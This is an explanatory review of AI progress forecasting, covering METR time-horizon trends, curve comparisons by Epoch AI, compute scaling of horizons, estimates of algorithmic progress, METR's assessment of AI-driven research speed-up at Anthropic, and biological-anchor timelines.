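With the 228 tasks, METR considered horizons reliable only up to 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a working month is 2.1 doublings away. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach a working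 month around April 2027 at the recent pace, or towards the end of 2027 at seven months per doubling.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. If Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, it is 8 hours. Reaching a working month from there would take 4.4 doublings, or 15 months at 105 days per doubling.

An error in the starting horizon also shifts the forecast date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 105 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in 13 months if it started at the central estimate, 17 months if it started at the bottom of the interval, and 5 months if it started at the top.

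The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the times people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. Counting the people who failed as well as those who succeeded would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend but not its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

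Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

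### Choosing a curve

A straight line on METR's chart already means exponential growth. Progress may also be speeding up or slowing down, and in April 2026 Epoch AI tested which shape predicts best. It compared eight curves, where y is capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace for reasoning models |
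| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Acceleration in proportion to the pace |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

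Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI applied the curves to ECI, its own mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems.

Adding adjustable terms to a curve can always bring it closer to past data, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. Epoch AI instead used an expanding-window test, in which, as in real forecasting, each prediction uses only earlier data. For ECI, it fitted all eight curves to results up to June 2024, used them to predict later results, and measured the errors. It then added one result at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. Its main score was the average error on predictions up to six months ahead.

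The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. One version fills in the days between releases, because companies releasing models more often puts more points on the chart, which can make progress look faster. To test whether a curve had ranked first by chance, they removed observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then ranked first.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly accelerated rather than following one straight line from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training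 on those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. It also cannot say what caused the change, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. Forecasters cannot tell from a past break when the next one will come. In early 2024 they could not have drawn this split, because there were no reasoning models to put on the second line.

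Six-month tests are too short to distinguish some curves that later diverge widely. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours. On one curve, every doubling takes 105 days. On another, the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months the second curve is only 5% higher, a difference far smaller than the error in any measured horizon. The second curve reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 470 days, about four months before the first, which takes 592. By day 1,050 the first curve has reached about 20 working years, while the second has become infinite because its shrinking doubling times add up to 105/0.1 = 1,050 days.

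Forecasters can't choose between these from the data alone, so they also use arguments about causes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a reason for each doubling to be easier than the last. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes well enough can keep working on a task of any length, so at some point its horizon becomes infinite. Redwood Research thinks this has already begun on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

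*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly, but once it uses a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The author expected the seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months does not yet show a slowdown.

In METR's original comparison, which covered models released up to March 2025, exponential growth in the time horizon fitted the data better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR does not fit an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A forecaster who expects a ceiling has to argue for it from a constraint, such as limits on compute.

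### Predicting capability from compute

To allow for faster or slower growth in compute, a forecaster needs a relation between compute and capability.

Scaling laws can forecast a larger model's prediction error, but forecasting its success at a task requires a second curve that relates prediction error to task score, fitted to models for which both are known. This second step is less reliable. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 60% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in task success, and the timing of that jump is hard to predict from small models that almost always fail.

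Few developers publish a full range of small and large models, so researchers also combine results from several model families. One family may turn compute into ability more efficiently than another because it has better data or methods, so researchers usually give each family its own starting level. They then assume that all families gain the same amount from each tenfold increase in compute, and estimate that shared slope.

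Whitfill and colleagues did this for time horizons. They took Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families with models of several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. For Llama they measured some horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they inferred others from benchmark scores. They then fitted

log(time horizon) = constant for each family and benchmark + γ × log(training compute)

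A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for the constants. The line levelled off a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the figure rose to 95%. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

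The researchers estimate that γ is 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve by the researchers' estimate of 3.5x a year, effective compute grows 14x a year and the horizon grows 14^0.454 = 3.3x, doubling every seven months. This agrees with METR's long-run trend, but the agreement is not independent evidence because the researchers used the same framework to estimate algorithmic progress.

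The recent pace is harder to explain this way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 10x a year, which would require effective compute to grow about 160x a year. With training compute growing 4x a year, algorithms would have to improve 40x a year, which is four times Epoch AI's best guess but within its wide interval. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may lengthen horizons more than the same amount of effective compute did in older models, which would mean that γ has changed.

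In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress, because the long-run growth rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to that of the compute used for experiments. If training compute and experiment compute both grew 2x a year instead of 4x, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would also grow half as fast, and its doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to 14. When the model includes human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

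The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. In the resulting projection, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

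Those delay estimates start from the seven-month doubling trend as it stood in 2025. If models reach a one-month horizon in 2027, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay later ones. Starting from an 80% horizon of 8 hours in September 2026, models need eight doublings to reach a horizon of one working year. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, that takes until early 2029.

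### When models outgrow the tasks

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the length of the available tasks limits what can be measured. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model succeeds at almost everything, the estimated task length at which it would succeed half the time depends on a handful of failures, or lies beyond the longest task. Doubling the number of long tasks reduced the top of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

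Long tasks are expensive to create and time. According to Faisal, the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, so Astra's figure of a working week depends partly on experts' guesses about how long people would need. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the earlier suite. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, models could get through that range very quickly, but if it rises more steeply there, they could take much longer than the trend suggests.

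Assessing a risk may require knowing when a model will almost never fail, which cannot yet be determined from horizons. The illustrative curve above, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, implies a 99% horizon of about five minutes, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve and hardly at all from observed failures. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

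In some recent results, the 50% and 80% horizons have also diverged. METR found very similar trends for the two, but readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% and close to it at 80%. Some suspected the 50% figure was noisy. A forecaster can guard against such noise by extrapolating both horizons.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR's tasks in early 2026 were all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon on solitary software tasks might still be unable to do a three-year project in an organization.

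### Tasks that are easy to check

Horizons differ most by kind of task. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. It had expected the horizon to be about four times longer, and now considers more than 100 times plausible. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

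AI models do better at tasks whose results are easy to check, for two reasons. Developers can reward right answers in training, and the trained model can write its own tests and revise its work until it passes them. A bad decision then wastes some time but does not ruin the result. A Redwood researcher gave AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, along with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. He used the same setup to have them try to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimized. They made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

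METR's November update included tasks of this second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's own use, and that the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

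Company data suggest an even larger gap. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios are hard to reconcile with Redwood's factor of two or three, though Naam and Redwood used different tasks, success rates and dates.

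METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If AI improves at the same pace on two kinds of task, a 20-fold gap between their horizons means that the weaker kind lags by 4.3 doublings, or 15 months if each doubling takes 105 days. If the rates differ, the lag changes over time. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend beyond mathematics and programming. Redwood Research thinks that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

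A forecaster should therefore start from the horizon for the work that creates the risk she is studying. The figure from METR's suite may be too low for breaking into computer systems, which is fairly easy to check because an attack either works or fails. It is probably too high for research inside an AI company. If Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks correspond to 16 hours of such research, using the middle of Redwood's range, a horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take 12 months if judgement improves as fast as coding has, and 24 months if judgement improves half as fast.

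## Forecasting algorithmic progress and its acceleration by AI

Algorithmic progress is the least certain part of effective compute, because researchers can count chips but have to infer how much methods have improved. The rate of improvement may also be changing now that AI does part of the research.

### Comparing old and new methods

If a developer needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some result with an old method and 10^21 with a new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The most direct way to measure such gains is to train models both ways. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for small language models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes gave gains of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together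 implies that a modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but the actual figure was 7.9. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains from separate inventions will therefore overestimate the total.

Retraining large models is expensive, so other researchers use records of past models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of 2.7x a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for newer models that match the capability of older ones with less compute. In such records, the models with the best methods often also used the most compute, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut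 the estimated total gain about tenfold.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year by attributing to algorithms the growth in time horizons that training compute could not explain. Their estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, which the other estimates mostly miss, but it depends on a slope they fitted to only two model families.

A fifth method uses the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study of how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures how efficiently finished models run, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

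| Method | Improvement per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Records of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Retraining, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | not given |
| Time horizons | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) |
| Price of running models | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%) |

These central estimates are all well below Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, though most of the intervals overlap with its range of 2x to 50x. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

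Some of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared two sets of improvements. The first replaced the model design and training method of GPT-2 (2019) with those of the recent OLMo-2. The second replaced the training text, a 2019 collection of web pages, with a carefully filtered 2025 collection. The better text contributed more. Forecasts of "algorithmic" progress therefore depend partly on the supply of good data.

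### Gains that appear only at large scale

In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100x of the 22,000x gain in algorithmic efficiency that earlier work had found for 2012 to 2023. They think most of the difference comes from scale. They trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9x at one level of prediction error and 29x at a lower level that took more compute to reach.

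They extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of about 3,360x:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7x from a better balance between model size and data
- 2.6x from everything else

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x.

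The result at 10^22 FLOP is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of either line would greatly change the result. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930x from the same study, about twice the current figure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also credited the transformer with much less, about 7x, or 20% of the total.

If the finding is right, the rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large models that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of the model processes each token. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as the transformers.

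A forecaster cannot hold algorithmic progress at 3x a year while assuming that compute stops growing, because most of that progress depends on scale. The 2.6x gain that does not depend on scale amounts to only 9% a year over 11 years. Limits on compute would take away much of the benefit of past inventions, and would make new ones harder to find if they show little benefit in small tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

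In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay METR.

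The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

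METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9 times that pace, and 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

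Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is especially hard to assess because the redactions include the reasons for it.

Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version that METR read, the central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both organizations used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. Some outside forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research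 had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The assessment has since changed many forecasts of when AI will automate research. It is also relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) addresses.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve much more than twice as fast. Let s be the share of growth in effective compute that algorithms normally supply, on a logarithmic scale. Compute supplies the other 1 − s. For the total to double, algorithms must supply 2 − (1 − s) = 1 + s, so they must speed up by a factor of

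(1 + s)/s

This is 3 if s is 1/2, and 2.5 if s is 2/3.

For example, suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 4x a year, so effective compute grows 16x a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 16², or 256x, a year. If compute still grows 4x, algorithmic efficiency must grow 64x. Since 64 is 4³, this is three years of algorithmic progress at the original pace in one year.

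Tadepalli uses a share of 0.46, with a range of 0.31 to 0.71, based on work by Whitfill and colleagues. Algorithmic progress would then have to become 3.2 times as fast, with a range of 2.4 to 4.2. The calculation assumes that each additional point on AECI requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, which nobody has established.

It also attributes the whole acceleration to better algorithms. If the forecaster counts only the 1.7x that METR guesses is due to AI, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of (0.7 + s)/s, which is 2.4 for a share of 1/2 and about 2 for a share of 2/3.

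Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the argument a step further, to the researchers themselves. They need compute to test their ideas, so speeding them up does not speed up discovery by the same factor. She assumes that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a)

with a = 1/2, so that the two inputs matter equally. If experiment compute keeps to its old trend, labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2x to 3x, which requires an uplift of 4x to 9x.

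That is the uplift needed when the acceleration begins. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a company that makes discoveries twice as fast reaches the harder ones sooner. Uplift therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that uplift is now about 10x, though she calls the figure very uncertain. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report.

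Other estimates give labour more weight than the 0.5 implied by equal weights. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.67 for OpenAI, and Greenblatt has suggested 0.55. At 0.67, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes an initial uplift of 2^(1/0.67), or 2.8x, instead of the 4x needed with equal weights.

The weight also affects how quickly uplift must rise afterwards. In the standard economic model of research, sustaining twice the pace of progress requires the logarithm of research input to grow twice as fast. Suppose experiment compute grows 4x a year and staff 1.6x, the figure Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. If compute and labour have equal weights, research input normally grows √(4 × 1.6) = 2.5x a year. At double the pace, it must grow 6.4x. Compute contributes √4 = 2x, leaving 3.2x for labour, so labour must grow 3.2², or about 10x, a year. Hiring provides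 1.6x, so the uplift from AI must grow 6.4x a year. An uplift that began at 4x would have to reach about 10x after six months.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Speed-up of algorithms | Equal weights, at the start | Equal weights, after six months | Labour weight 0.67, at the start | Labour weight 0.67, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 10x | 2.8x | 5x |
| 2.5x | 6.3x | 25x | 3.9x | 9x |
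| 3x | 9x | 58x | 5.2x | 16x |

Cotra's 10x uplift is consistent with algorithmic progress doubling in speed if labour and compute have equal weights, or becoming 2.5x as fast with the higher weight on labour. An uplift of 58x is far above what even Anthropic's staff report. If algorithmic progress really has been three times as fast for six months, then either labour matters more than compute or something besides AI labour has contributed.

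Labour could also matter less than Cotra assumes. If its weight were 1/3, doubling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of 8x at the start. Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their main model that experiment compute was the only input, in which case no amount of AI labour would speed up algorithmic progress.

### Measuring uplift directly

Uplift can mean several things, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the version that Cotra's calculation requires. By this definition, AI gives a company 4x uplift if the company would do equally well without AI but with technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because they would have to coordinate with one another. If AI makes a worker four times as fast at only one kind of task,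 the uplift is less than 4x.

**Staff surveys.** *wunan's Shortform* reports that an early Anthropic survey of heavy users gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The median in the company's March 2026 survey was 4x, and a figure of 12x followed in the autumn. The rise is probably real, but the levels are doubtful. METR's May review (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. When the company reported the 4x figure, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the true uplift was that high. Staff may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, and they cannot observe how long the work would have taken without it.

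**Code volume.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure could imply for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a share b of their time coding, and AI does not help with the rest of their work, then

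uplift = (increase in code)^b

With b = 1/2, an eightfold increase gives √8, or about 2.8x. Kwa also varied how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, and the result stayed between about 2.75x and 2.9x. The share of time spent coding matters more. The formula gives 1.9x at 30% and 4.3x at 70%.

Some of the extra code may be worth little. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and people now have it write tools they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. In METR's trial with developers, those using AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4x, which lowers the estimated uplift from 2.8x to about 2.1x. But AI probably also helps with work other than coding, and if it speeds that work up by 1.3x, the original estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central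 estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which open-source developers could use AI on only a random selection of their tasks. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial measured working time, so it avoids the errors of self-reports. But it is out of date, and the developers' inexperience with AI partly explains the slowdown. Repeating the trial has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and if those who benefit most don't take part, the trial will underestimate the uplift from AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at about 2x.

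An uplift of 2.5x would not produce the acceleration that METR found. With a labour weight of 0.5, it speeds up algorithmic progress by √2.5, or 1.6x, and if algorithms account for half of overall progress, it speeds up overall progress by 1.3x. With a labour weight of 0.67 and algorithms accounting for 2/3 of overall progress, the overall speedup is 1.6x. Anthropic's models have improved since Kwa made his estimate, so uplift may now be much higher. But the only figure as high as Cotra's 10x comes from informal self-reports, which are the kind of evidence most likely to be inflated.

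### Other explanations for the steeper slope

Anthropic may have caught up with an improvement that OpenAI made earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because AI agents in 2024 were too weak. Both accelerations could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

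This would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, but not why METR, which saw the unredacted data, attributes most of the current pace to AI. Future scores should help settle the question. If reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the present rate, or more slowly once Anthropic can no longer increase that training so quickly. If AI assistance is the cause, Anthropic's scores should rise even faster, and OpenAI's should accelerate a second time.

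The slope may also partly reflect a single jump. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family above its earlier Opus models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. If the jump came from a larger model, it would not repeat every year, and extending the 1.9x slope would overestimate future progress.

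Including models that Anthropic has not released makes the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, and that with public models alone, one could still argue for a jump with no lasting change of pace. Unreleased models are useful evidence of what a company can do, but they reach a given score before any public model does. If the earlier period includes fewer of them, they can exaggerate a change in slope by shifting mainly the recent part of the line to earlier dates.

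METR's time horizons do not clearly show that progress has doubled in pace either. Early in 2026, horizons for models released since 2024 were doubling every 89 days. The November update gives a doubling time of about 110 days. The two figures come from different tasks and include other developers' models, so they cannot rule out an acceleration at Anthropic, but they are a reason not to apply the 1.9x figure to the whole industry.

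More compute for experiments could also have contributed, since experiments produce better algorithms and Anthropic's total compute has been growing about 6x a year. METR's finding about compute concerns training, not experiments.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Better models speed up research, and the research produces better models. This loop can speed up progress indefinitely only if each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment makes such a loop moderately more likely. Compute growth did not accelerate, so if AI labour nearly doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of compute for experiments cannot yet be a severe limit, though it could become one later. He also notes that if AI labour was not the main cause, research itself must have become more productive, which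 would strengthen a different part of the loop.

Tadepalli uses past growth rates to estimate how strong the loop would be if physical compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. His model requires that the range of research tasks AI can do grows fast enough, and that the compute needed to run it falls fast enough. The second condition looks harder to meet. Combining several estimates, he finds that efficiency has grown 2.5x a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), while research staff have grown 2.4x (0.86). The ratio of the logarithmic rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the loop needs a ratio above 1.

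Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He does not treat this as the probability of runaway progress, partly because the model leaves out compute for experiments. The model is more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced runaway progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

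The ratio depends heavily on whether gains that depend on scale are counted. One of the estimates that Tadepalli combines excludes those gains and is 0.09 a year. Using that estimate alone would lower the ratio to 0.1. Doubling the total research done so far would then make AI only about 7% more efficient, and progress could not keep accelerating without larger training runs.

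## Combining the forecasts into a date

To get a date from a projection of effective compute, a forecaster also has to estimate how much transformative AI would need. Some forecasting models base this estimate on the human brain or on scaling laws, then find the year when a developer could afford that much. Others extrapolate a measure of capability, such as time horizon or uplift, to find when it would reach a chosen milestone.

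### Biological anchors

Early forecasters compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using biology as a guide. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describes the method, which works roughly like this:

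1. Estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs.
2. Use that figure to make several guesses ("anchors") about the training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods.
3. Weight the guesses by plausibility to get a probability distribution for the requirement.
4. Forecast how much training compute the biggest spender could buy each year, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement.
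5. For each year, add up the share of the distribution that the biggest spender could afford.

One of the six anchors was the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another was the computation all animal brains performed over evolution. A third used the amount of information in the human genome. The other three assumed a model about as powerful as a brain and differed in whether it had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

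Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, slowing as it approached 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount of compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. The model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

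### What went wrong with the 2050 date

Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Their estimates for spending and chip prices were close, but they ignored the lengthening of training runs. They also expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, but they improved about 3x.

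According to the blog, the requirement is about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 took, which was about 10^23 FLOP. The table shows how long compute would take to grow that much at a constant rate, starting in mid-2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 8.3x, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13.1 | 2033 |
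| 10.7x, correcting everything | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 36x, if algorithms improve 10x a year | 7.7 | 2028 |

Cotra's own date was later than the one in the first row because she expected growth to slow. The last row uses Epoch AI's more recent best guess for algorithmic progress, and changing that one input moves the date by well over a decade.

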